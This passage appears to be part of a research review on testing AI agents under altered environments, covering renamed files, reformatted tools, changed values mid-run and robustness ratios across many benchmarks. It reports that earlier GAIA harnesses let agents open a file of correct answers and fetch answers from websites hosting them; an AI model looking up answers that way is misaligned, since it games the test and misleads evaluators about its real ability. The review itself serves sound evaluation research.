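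AGNI keeps only changes that defeat the original reference solution, so these losses exclude harmless changes and don't estimate the damage from an ordinary software update. If one in five comparable changes defeated that solution and the other four did no harm, the average loss on Endless Terminals would be about 6 points instead of 31. The requirement that GPT-5.5 succeed at least once lowers the average loss by removing the hardest changes. It also favours GPT-5.5 over the other models, because GPT-5.5 has already solved both versions of every pair in the test.

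The filter is still reasonable for a path-changing test, because such a test is supposed to block the usual route. AGNI's blocks also affected models that it hadn't used to build them. In 91 to 99 percent of runs, depending on the model and dataset, the agent used the part of the environment that AGNI had changed.

### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on terminal tasks. ECHO, one of the two training methods in the table, adds training on predicting the terminal's output. The scores are for held-out tasks from Endless Terminals.

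| Training | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Altered as share of original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20 |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20 |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 38 |
| GRPO, altered versions of half the tasks, ordinary versions of the rest | 56.2 | 27.6 | 49 |
| GRPO, both versions of each task | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49 |
| The same, with the agent labelling the purpose of each command | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59 |

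Ordinary GRPO training raised the score by about 21 points in the original environments and by 4 in the altered ones, so the gap in points grew. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones more than doubled success in altered environments and barely reduced it in the original ones. Whether the agent saw both versions of the same task made little difference.

In the last row, the agent had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Labeling helped, but rewarding particular labels was risky. One such reward made the agent diagnose or revise soon after 88 percent of failures, up from 32 percent, but success in altered environments fell from 37.9 to 25.1 percent. The agent received this reward for trying new fixes after a failure, whether or not they worked.

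The held-out tasks were new, but AGNI generated the changes in both training and testing. On TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks, training on both versions raised the score on altered tasks only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent. Liu and colleagues had also found that training on altered tool schemas barely helped with kinds of change that were absent from training.

### Values and rules that change during a run

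AGNI's changes are made before the agent starts, while those in *EnvOS* are made after the agent has read the old value. In the clinic task, where a session moves to another location, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 runs when given no further information, 2 of 16 when given a reminder and a link to the session record, and 15 of 16 when the booking page showed the new location. It followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with a reminder.

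In the insurance task, the agent has to approve

min(claim − deductible, current limit).

For a claim of €900 with a deductible of €100, cutting the limit from €1,000 to €600 reduces the correct approval from €800 to €600. Claude Opus 5 got all ten cases right without help. When the approval page showed the current policy, Claude Sonnet 5 went from one right to nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to five. With ten cases each, Gemini's improvement could be due to chance, and Sonnet's is not significant after correcting for all the tests in the paper.

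Opus's two results may differ because of the instructions. The insurance task refers to the policy in force at the time of approval, while nothing in the clinic task suggests that a location might move. Rereading a record also uses some of the 48 allowed actions. It is debatable whether an agent should recheck everything it read a minute earlier, so the tester should decide what counts as reasonable care before calling the clinic runs failures.

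Before any model runs, *EnvOS* checks that the test is sound by requiring a scripted agent that handles the change to succeed and scripts with known weaknesses to fail. In control runs, an unrelated record changes instead, and Opus passed all three of these in the clinic task. The main comparisons all include the change, so they measure the effect of showing the new value but don't measure how much the change itself reduced success.

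A changed rule is harder to detect than a changed value, because the rule isn't written in any record. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the agent repeatedly chooses one of four actions, from the mildest to the strongest intervention, in cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. A hidden rule determines which action is best. The agent can try out invented cases to learn the rule, and it sees how well its choices on the real cases worked. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One factor is replaced by another, and the effect of a second factor is reversed.

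Six of the eight models had learned enough for the change to lower their scores. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, they lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change and never fully recovered. Wang and colleagues also asked each agent to describe the rule before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3 percent of eligible episodes overall, 65.6 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2 percent for Qwen3.8-27B.

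Forcing the agents to experiment more raised the average number of distinct trial cases from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by 2.0 points. Letting the agents keep a record of past cases and results raised scores by 9.4 points. The agents could evidently reason about evidence but were poor at collecting it. They also found it easier to notice that a new factor mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect.

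Saved notes create the same risk across tasks. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, let 20 models keep notes through a series of tasks in each of 18 simulated applications, which changed without warning. Notes were very useful overall. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74.0 out of 100 with them and 24.8 without. But with notes it averaged 39.1 on the first task after a change, and no model correctly recorded more than 38 percent of the necessary updates after that task. Those first tasks may also have been harder than average, so the lower scores don't cleanly measure the harm from outdated notes.

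### Attention or recovery skill

Critics can reply that these tests measure two abilities at once. An agent may notice that the environment has changed but lack the skill to finish the task, so its failure would be weak evidence of whether it reads its environment.

The reply is largely correct for path-changing tests. Singh and colleagues used a GPT-5.5 judge to label how far each run on the altered Endless Terminals tasks had progressed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of runs, but differed in what they did next. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5 percent of runs and successfully changed its approach in 77.5 percent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 percent for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7 percent of runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8 percent.

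Telling the agent about the change helps to separate the two abilities. Singh and colleagues added a description of the change to the instruction, without advice on how to handle it, and calculated the share of the gap that this closed:

ρ_rec = (P_disc − P_novel) / (P_base − P_novel),

where P_disc is the success rate with the description. If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of the original tasks, 60 percent of the altered ones and 80 percent with the description, it has recovered two-thirds of the gap. On Endless Terminals the average was 71.7 percent, with a range from 59.2 to 82.1 across models. The remainder reflects the difficulty of the altered task for an agent that knows what has changed. The 71.7 percent isn't purely a measure of attention, though, because the description also saves the agent the work of diagnosing the cause.

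Output-changing tests can avoid much of the problem, since the new task need not be harder. Paying INV-09 takes the same steps as paying INV-17. The wrong answers can also help show why an agent failed. If it pays INV-17 a second time, it has probably missed the earlier payment, whereas a payment of €98.00 against INV-09 suggests that it had the right plan but made a mistake carrying it out. In the insurance task, Claude Sonnet 5 used the old limit in nine of its ten unaided runs. It could do the calculation, because it got nine cases right when the page showed the current policy.

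In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) removed the need for recovery skill by placing a complete solution in the environment. On Terminal-Bench, where the solution was a file in the working folder, agents came across it in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or executed it in only 37 to 50 percent. On AppWorld, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.5 percent of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model used the command in only 0.5 percent. GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned Command A Reasoning used it in fewer than 7 percent of runs.

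An honest agent might avoid such a file because it looks like cheating or a trap. Engländer and colleagues looked at agents that found a solution but did not use it, and had a language model read their reasoning from that point on. They report that this reasoning did not mention the solution. Agents also used the solution more often when they reasoned more. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11 percent of runs at low reasoning effort and 37 percent at high effort.

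An agent that ignores the solution has not failed the task, because it can still complete it in the usual way. The altered environment is easier than the original, so the relation to check is Enişer's relaxation relation, under which success should not fall. Success for gpt-oss-120b rose by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

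An agent that succeeds more often can pay less attention to its environment. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on either AppWorld tasks or a broader range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld with the solution available, the AppWorld-trained version had a higher pass@1 (44.2 percent versus 34.5 percent) but used the solution in fewer runs (3.7 percent versus 6.3 percent).

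## The view that harmless changes rarely break strong agents

The third view assumes that capable models were trained on so many field names, date styles and interfaces that moderate, meaning-preserving changes lower their performance only slightly. If so, testers would do better to use their runs to test other kinds of change.

The broadest evidence comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that each have one short correct answer and require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known faults.

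### Mild, medium and severe changes

Rabanser and colleagues define three strengths of change to the environment:

| Strength | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mild | Naming conventions, so that "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" |
| Medium | The same, plus the format of dates, times and numbers, and the structure of responses |
| Severe | All of these, plus abbreviations such as "flt_no", nested records made flat or flat ones nested, irrelevant context, and noise in the tools' output |

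The experiment ran at medium strength. When the τ-bench agent looks up a flight, a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", the status "confirmed" becomes "CONFIRMED", and the record is wrapped in an outer object that marks the request as successful. The tools' parameter names change too, so the agent has to supply "reservationId" instead of "reservation_id".

Before executing a call, the harness translates the new parameter names back into the old ones. The same code then updates the same database, and the original verifier checks the result. In the notation T = (d, s₀, U, v), only the tools U and the form of their output change, so h is the identity.

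The GAIA version edits the question as well as the environment, so a lower score could come from either change. In one example, a question about the population of Paris gains a "Please" and a "Thank you", loses its capital P and has its date written out.

Some severe changes may not be harmless. One replaces the cabin class "basic_economy" with "Y", which airlines normally use for full-fare economy, so an agent that books the wrong cabin after that change may have read the code correctly.

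### The robustness ratio

Rabanser and colleagues measure environment robustness as

R = min(changed accuracy / original accuracy, 1).

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an original accuracy of 79.5 percent and a ratio of changed to original accuracy of 0.919. Accuracy after the changes must then be 73.1 percent, or 19 of the 26 tasks. Each task is worth 3.8 points, so the drop of 6.4 points is less than two tasks.

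A drop that small could easily be chance. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but the original accuracy of 79.5 percent fits 62 successes in 78 runs, which would be three runs per task. The accuracy after the changes fits a single run per task. GPT-5.5's consistency score implies that its three original runs gave different results on five of the 26 tasks. With that much variation, the difference between one run of the whole set and the average of three others has a standard deviation of about 6 points even when nothing has changed.

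Capping the ratio at 1 hides improvements. If an agent solves 20 tasks originally and 23 after the change, its ratio is reported as 1 instead of 1.15. The cap also lowers averages. Suppose the change has no effect, but by chance the agent solves 17 tasks in one test and 23 in another. Its ratios are 0.85 and 1.15, which average 1, but capping the second lowers the average to 0.925.

Even without the cap, a ratio of 1 wouldn't mean that the change left the agent unaffected. An agent that fails five tasks it used to solve and solves five it used to fail also scores 1. A metamorphic test compares runs task by task, so it would detect all ten reversals, though repeated runs are needed to tell which were caused by the change and which by chance.

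The ratio is especially unstable for weak agents. On τ-bench, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5 percent and a ratio of 0.938, slightly better than GPT-5.5's. That ratio corresponds to five successes after the change, and one more failure would have lowered it to 0.75.

### Near the ceiling

The table's GPT-5.2 figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and its GAIA figures come from Princeton HAL's leaderboard and HAL's pages for GPT-5.5 and Google's models.

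| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy (%) | Ratio, changed environment | Ratio, paraphrased instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 62.8 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

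Across all 15 agents on GAIA, the ratio for environment changes averaged 0.98 and ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, with eight agents at the cap of 1.00. For paraphrased instructions, it averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues also found no systematic link between environment robustness and question difficulty.

At least one agent scored well below the maximum on τ-bench. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages scores from GAIA and τ-bench, lists one agent at 0.82. Since no agent scored below 0.91 on GAIA, that agent must have lost about a quarter of its successes on τ-bench.

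These averages give some support to limiting the third view to strong agents. The seven agents with an average accuracy above 60 percent had a mean ratio of 0.98, and none was below 0.94. The other eight had a mean ratio of 0.92. But part of that difference is probably an artefact. Weaker agents have fewer successes, so their ratios vary more by chance, and the cap removes the upward half of that variation.

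Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical disruption but remain sensitive to wording. However, the two tests weren't equally demanding. The environment changes were set to the middle of three strengths, while the paraphrases imitated hurried typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and they don't always preserve the task. One example rewords a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but it names both France and Paris, which leaves the agent less to work out. A paraphrase that blurred the required answer format could make the task harder, because GAIA accepts only answers that match the key apart from minor formatting.

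### How demanding were the changes?

Rabanser and colleagues say that their changes cover only a subset of the shifts agents face in practice, leaving out database migrations, new API versions and altered document layouts, and they don't conclude that agents are robust in general. They also used only two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of agents' work, and a single harness for each. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero where the model allowed it, and they note that this may overstate reliability for agents that perform best at a higher setting.

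A companion test shows how a ceiling can arise from a mild disturbance. Rabanser and colleagues disrupted 20 percent of tool calls with faults such as timeouts, and most agents again scored close to 1. But in their published code, the software that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees an error only when all three retries fail, which happens in

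0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2 percent of calls.

According to the *Tracker*, earlier versions of the GAIA harness also let agents open a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosted them. An agent that looks up the answer will be stable under almost any reformatting. The final results come from a repaired harness that removes the answers from the file and blocks common sites hosting them.

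Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, which covers 12 agents and seems to predate the repairs, reports ratios between 0.67 and 0.78 for four agents, all with original accuracies below 35 percent. The current minimum is higher, but the repairs may not be the reason, because the list of agents also differs. The difference is still a reason not to treat a ratio as a fixed property of a model.

### Other tests of current models

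*StressWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web agents, found a similar pattern with larger losses. Most models kept close to 80 percent or more of their original performance when the test added noise, pop-ups or execution failures. A model that keeps 80 percent still loses a fifth of its successes, and few businesses would consider that harmless. Under two forms of semantic remapping, GPT-5.2 kept 52 and 42 percent and a GLM model kept 45 and 44 percent. GPT-5.2 also needed more than 60 additional steps under one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 held up comparatively well.

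Robot control offers weaker support, because the evidence concerns individual actions, and an agent can reach for the right object and still fail the task. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), general-purpose frontier agents directed a robot without special training. They still acted on the object they said they would when the scene contained unfamiliar objects or visual distractors. Specialised robot-control models, by contrast, often lose much of their performance under visual changes.

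The tool-schema experiments gave mixed support, with little harm from most relabelling but much more from merging tools.

*AgentPerturb* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the third view. It tested ten frontier models from seven providers on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Each task had one altered version per family of change, and the total of 300 altered runs per model and benchmark implies twelve families. All runs used OpenAI's Codex CLI as the harness and the benchmarks' own graders. Every model lost performance on both benchmarks.

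The losses also varied between models that had been equally successful on the original tasks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max each solved 64 percent of the original tasks on the APEX-Agents benchmark, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much after the changes. The comparison used 25 original tasks, each worth 4 percentage points, so the models may differ in ability despite their equal scores. The overall losses count against the third view only where the change was an invariance relation. A loss after a tool stops working, for example, is compatible with that view.

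### Different agents or different changes

Much of the disagreement appears to come from differences in the kind of change tested. GPT-5.2 kept 89 percent of its successes when Rabanser and colleagues reformatted τ-bench's tools, but kept only about half when *StressWeb* remapped a web interface. The tasks and harnesses also differed, so the comparison isn't exact. GPT-5.5 lost more on AGNI's terminal tasks than on GAIA, but AGNI keeps only changes that defeat a known solution.

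AgentLM-7B depends on familiar action names, so the third view is more plausible for models with varied training than for all models with high benchmark scores.

Another possible cause is how strictly the harness enforces the changed interface. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), an agent that uses an action's original name after a renaming gets an error. A harness that silently accepts both names would let the same agent pass without noticing the change. A lenient harness had a similar effect in Liu and colleagues' test of merged tools.

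A shared experiment could separate these explanations by running the same agents on the same tasks in one harness. It would test mild, medium and severe versions of renaming, reformatting, merging tools and remapping an interface. Before running any agent, the testers would replay a known solution, translated into the new interface, to confirm that each change preserved the route and the outcome. They would also need people to judge the new names. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, several reviewers check that each synonym keeps the action's meaning, makes the task neither easier nor harder, and fits the other names in that environment.

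Changes that block the usual route would form a separate group. Each renamed interface would be tested both rejecting and accepting the old names, giving uncapped differences for each task. With 200 tasks and five runs per version, random variation between runs would produce a standard error of about 1 point for an agent as variable as GPT-5.5.

If severe renaming barely lowered the agents' performance while mild merging lowered it a lot, the kind of change would explain most of the disagreement. If performance instead fell steadily with strength for every kind of change, the ceiling that Rabanser and colleagues found would largely reflect their choice of medium-strength changes. It is also possible that some agents withstand all these changes and others very few, though *AgentPerturb* found that the ranking of models by robustness differed between its two benchmarks. The easiest first step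 would be to repeat the τ-bench experiment at the severe setting, after replacing ambiguous codes such as "Y".

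## Renamed files, relabelled entities and reordered interface elements

A renaming or reordering is neutral only if the old names and positions carried no information the task needs. If "northwind-march" is renamed "scan-0417" but the accounting record also gives the supplier and the date, the agent loses no needed information, so a failure after the renaming is a defect. If those details appear only inside the PDF, the renaming makes the task harder. Much of the disagreement over renaming experiments is about which of these cases they resemble.

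### One map for every reference

A consistent renaming uses a one-to-one map ρ from old names to new ones and applies it everywhere the old names occur, including records, links, scripts, tool arguments and the instruction. If two files ended up with the same name, neither the agent nor the verifier could tell them apart. Let F(s, a) be the state that results from taking action a in state s. The software treats the names as mere labels if

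F(ρ(s), ρ(a)) = ρ(F(s, a))

for every state and action within the agent's reach. In words, renaming everything and then acting gives the same result as acting and then renaming everything.

One missed reference can make the renamed environment behave differently. Suppose the accounting system attaches the PDF to each payment and reads its path, "/shared/northwind-march.pdf", from a configuration file. The tester renames the PDF to "scan-0417.pdf" and updates the link in the invoice record but forgets the configuration file. When the agent pays INV-17, the system looks for the old path, finds nothing and rejects the payment. Success may fall from 18 runs in 20 to none, although the agent did the same thing as before. An agent might copy the PDF back to its old path and then pay, but a verifier that forbids unexpected changes would fail it for the extra file.

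Plain search-and-replace can also change identifiers it should leave alone. Changing INV-1 to INV-90, for example, also turns INV-17 into INV-907. Even a correct renaming can change the order of files, since renaming "northwind-march" to "scan-0417" can move it down a folder sorted by name. A tester who wants to study the effect of names alone has to keep the order fixed.

The equation describes only the software. It can hold whether the new name is helpful, meaningless or misleading, so it doesn't show whether the agent has lost a clue.

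### "recipient_id" and "receiver"

A single name can give an agent a lot of information. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (MCP is the Model Context Protocol), Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models two email tools that differed in one parameter name, with 200 trials per model for each comparison. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Such differences are common in public registries, where Li, Qiao and Gao found 78 distinct sets of parameters among 169 tools named "send_email".

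| Standard name | Altered name | Trials in which the model chose the altered tool, range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| to | recipient_id | 1.0–10.0 |
| to | receiver | 35.2–51.0 |
| body | text | 45.5–54.6 |

A model choosing at random would pick the altered tool half the time. The result in the first row is probably due to the name "recipient_id", which suggests an internal identifier, such as a customer number, while the user had supplied an email address. In many real systems, an address in an identifier field would produce an error. The schema specified only that the field took a string, so a careful human programmer might well have made the same choice. Lack of overlap with the request can't explain the result, because the word "receiver" never appeared in the requests either.

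On this reading, the result is not evidence of fragility, because the experimenters only stipulated that the two tools were equivalent and never ran any tool. When Li, Qiao and Gao gave the corresponding fields of both tools the same description, the models chose the standard tool in 50 to 60 percent of trials, down from 90 to 99 percent. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that most models cope with opaque tool names, since the tools in that study kept their descriptions.

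A field's name can still lead a model to choose the wrong tool. In another test, the user asked to copy in a second person, and only one of the two tools had a "cc" field. All five models chose that tool in every valid trial when its recipient field was named "to". When the field was named "recipient_id", GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in only 53 to 67 percent of trials. In the rest, they picked the tool that could not copy in the second person. An agent in that position could try to find the recipient's identifier or tell the user about the problem, but the experiment ended with the first call.

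In the same study, when two order-placing tools differed only in their tool names or server names, all five models picked the first one listed in 92 to 100 percent of trials. This apparent bias does no harm if both tools do the same thing, because the final state is the same either way. Position mattered most when the model had little other reason to choose. In the "cc" test with the field named "to", the models chose the right tool even when it was listed second.

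To separate the two influences, Li, Qiao and Gao modelled the probability of choosing tool i as

Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common form of the schema and 0 otherwise, β measures the preference for that form, and γᵢ measures the pull of position i. One comparison used tools for proposing a change to a code repository. The common form had separate fields for the owner and the repository, and the other had a single field for both. When the request named the two separately, β was 3.82 for GPT-5.4 mini, or odds of about 46 to 1 in favour of the separate fields at equal positions. When the request gave a single path, "cedar-labs/web-dashboard", β fell to 1.95, or about 7 to 1. For Qwen3.7-Plus it fell from 6.05 to −1.01, so the preference reversed. A tester therefore can't classify a schema change without looking at the accompanying instruction.

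### Renaming tools to suit the model

If names influence agents this much, a developer could choose them to help. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, proposed a method called PA-Tool that does this without any training. Small models often call plausible tools that don't exist, presumably because they fall back on names that were common in their training data. PA-Tool finds out which names the model expects:

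1. It shows the model a description of a tool or parameter and asks for a name, 32 times, with some randomness.
2. It scores each suggestion by counting how many of the others are nearly identical to it. Two names count as nearly identical if the number of single-character edits between them is at most a fifth of the length of the longest suggestion.
3. It adopts the name with the highest score and stores the pair of old and new names, so that the harness can translate calls back.

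The method helped in most of the tests, which covered Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On single-turn tool selection in RoTBench, a benchmark of 105 cases, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 58.1 to 68.6 percent. On MetaTool, a larger benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 43.6 to 60.6 percent at recognising that no available tool was suitable. Exceptions included Qwen2.5-3B, which fell from 75.1 to 72.6 percent on tasks that required several tools.

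Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to familiarity, but the model invents each new name from the tool's description, so the name may also be more informative than the old one. Two human annotators who looked for more intuitive names often achieved similar gains. Their names raised Llama-3.1-8B's score at distinguishing similar tools from 61.5 to 69.3 percent, while PA-Tool's names raised it to 70.4 percent. A fair test of familiarity would compare names that people judge equally informative but that differ in familiarity.

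A drop in performance after renaming is hard to interpret on its own if the original names suited the model. Two models can also score differently on a benchmark partly because its names suit one of them better. A tester can reduce this problem by running each task under several sets of sensible names and treating the original set as just one of them.

### Renaming across a code repository

Software repositories are the best place to study consistent renaming, because programming tools can find every use of a name and a test suite can detect mistakes. For the master's thesis *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Delft University of Technology, 2026), Drăgoi renamed classes, methods and variables in two Java projects, changing about 900 names in each of 25 tasks.

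GPT-5 mini suggested new names with similar meanings, and the program skipped any that clashed with existing ones. The program stored the accepted names in a map and applied the same map to a second copy of the project that contained the tests for the task, so that the tests used the new names too. GPT-5 mini also updated the names in the task description. The program prevented the mistake of forgetting a configuration file by leaving many names alone, including those of classes that non-Java files refer to, variables tied to database columns, and public methods that only outside software might call.

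Two further versions added changes on top of the renaming. One rewrote control flow, for instance by turning "for" loops into "while" loops. The other also reordered the methods in each class, using whichever of ten random orders moved them furthest. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex, running on GPT-5.1-codex, attempted each version ten times. The table gives the average change in score from the original code, in percentage points.

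| Version | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Renamed, control flow rewritten | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Renamed, control flow rewritten, methods reordered | +2.1 | +0.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant in a paired test. They are also smaller than the variation between runs of the same task, which had a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Drăgoi concludes that the agents are probably robust in practice but says that the experiment can't prove it. The changes may also have made the agents read more. With all three changes, Claude Code read 15.7 percent more lines and Codex 14.3 percent more, but only Claude Code's increase was statistically significant, and it was based on just 13 tasks.

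The score is the percentage of a project's tests that pass. Most tasks have 100 to 400 tests, many of which already passed before the agent started, so a patch that leaves the bug in place could still score well. The agents' rate of fixing the bug may therefore have changed even though the average scores barely did. The renaming also covered only files within two steps of those in the known solution, so an agent could still have recognised the project from the other files.

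Earlier studies of models without tools found larger effects. In one that Drăgoi cites, similar changes lowered success at program repair by 4.1 percent for GPT-4o and 16.0 percent for a Llama 3.1 model. The effects may be smaller for agents because they can run the code, read the error and try again, but the agents also used newer models.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, reached a very different result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. They changed each repository in three ways:

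- They replaced direct imports of libraries with a chain of four forwarding files.
- They renamed the file that needed fixing and put a folder with its old name in its place. A short file in the folder forwards to the renamed one. Nearby they added decoys, which look like the real file but contain small errors and never run.
- They moved constants out of the code and into separate data files.

After the changes, the project's existing tests still passed, and the tests for the bug passed with the known fix applied. But all eight models solved fewer tasks and opened more files.

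| Model | Solved, original (%) | Solved, changed (%) | Files opened, original | Files opened, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2 | 65.4 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 | 63.2 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6 | 54.4 | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0 | 52.0 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2 | 42.6 | 4.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8 | 53.4 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
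| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 18.2 | 1.7 | 7.1 |

The average fell by 17 points, from 66.8 to 49.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 12 points in *RepoMirage* but showed no loss as part of Claude Code in Drăgoi's experiment. The two experiments differ in their languages, harnesses and scores, and also in the kind of renaming. Drăgoi replaced each name with a near-synonym and updated the references. In *RepoMirage*, the old name remains and leads to a forwarding file, and convincing fakes sit beside the real code.

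*RepoMirage* is a poor test of renaming alone because the decoys are distractors and the forwarding files and data files lengthen the search. Each of the three changes lowered success by itself, but the second combines a new name with a wrapper and decoys. Names were also a legitimate shortcut in the original repositories. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8 percent of the tasks it solved, which is efficient if the bug report and the file names point to the right place.

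The losses still show a weakness, because the agents had all the information they needed to trace the code. In a follow-up task, the forwarding file no longer identified the real file, and the agent had to work it out by comparing the candidates. GPT-5 succeeded in 35.9 percent of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 59.9 percent. When the agents were given a general description of how the repository was arranged, which did not identify the real file, these rates rose to 60.6 and 84.5 percent. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents open enough files but fail to understand how they fit together.

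### People, products and accounts

Relabelling an entity means giving a person, product or account a new name while keeping everything else about it. The expected output depends on where the tester changes the name. Suppose the Northwind accounts also contain an unpaid €310.00 invoice from a supplier called Eastgate, and the tester swaps the two suppliers' names. If the swap covers both the records and the instruction, the relation is an invariance relation, because the agent must pay the same €1,250.40 as before, now to a supplier called Eastgate. If the swap covers only the records, the relation is output-changing, because the instruction still names Northwind, whose most recent unpaid invoice is now the one for €310.00.

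Both versions are worth running. The first can expose an agent that treats one supplier differently because of its name, and the second can expose an agent that remembers the answer. Swapping existing names also avoids making the task harder by introducing an unfamiliar one.

Some labels do more than identify an item. Renaming a product from "wireless mouse" to "P-4471" removes its description. International bank account numbers contain check digits, so software may reject a random replacement. A well-known company's name also evokes what the model learned about that company in training, which may or may not be relevant to the task.

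Much of what an agent sees on a phone depends on the phone's owner. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, built versions of the same mobile apps for different simulated users. They kept the apps' structure fixed but matched posts and other content to each user's interests. Some tasks had the same target for every user, such as a particular post, and others used a target from that user's own content.

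Six open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, including UI-TARS-1.5, MAI-UI and three from the Qwen3-VL and GUI-Owl families, completed between 47.5 and 53.7 percent of tasks. The largest gap between the best and worst user was 9.3 points. Agents completed a task for every user in only 16.7 to 25.8 percent of cases. Much of this inconsistency could be random. With three users, an agent that succeeds half the time regardless of the user would succeed for all of them only 12.5 percent of the time.

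Park and colleagues also compared individual steps and found that agents' completion rates were 7 to 15 points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that were the same for everyone. When the target came from the user's own content, the gap was 9 to 22 points. A common error was selecting the wrong item. These comparisons involve different screens, though, and finding one post among many is probably harder than pressing a standard navigation button. The comparison between users is cleaner because the request stays the same. But the surrounding content and its order change together, so it is closer to a test with new distractors than to pure relabelling.

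The training results show why average success is not enough. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average success from 47.5 to 55.1 percent but lowered the share of tasks it completed for every user from 22.5 to 20.0 percent. A second stage of training compared attempts at the same task in two users' apps and rewarded success on the user-specific steps. For users not in the training data, this raised average success to 64.5 percent and the share of tasks completed for every user to 27.5 percent.

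### Layout, order and hidden information

Reordering a list in a graphical interface can also change which rows the agent sees. Suppose the invoice page shows ten rows at a time. If the tester shuffles those ten rows, the agent has the same information and needs the same number of actions. If the tester clicks a column heading to sort by amount and INV-17 moves to the second page, the agent has to turn the page. The second change is path-changing because translating the agent's old clicks to the new layout would not add that step.

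Published tests of interface changes often combine the two. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven agents on 207 tasks, with and without interface noise. Of these tasks, 172 were on copies of websites and 35 were in Android apps. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six agents ran on GPT-5.5. Each agent had three attempts at each version of a task, with at most ten steps per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded.

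| Agent | Platform | Passed, clean (%) | Passed, noisy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | Desktop and web | 85.6 | 71.4 |
| WebVoyager | Web | 31.3 | 17.9 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Mobile | 40.0 | 25.7 |
| AppAgent | Mobile | 40.0 | 8.6 |

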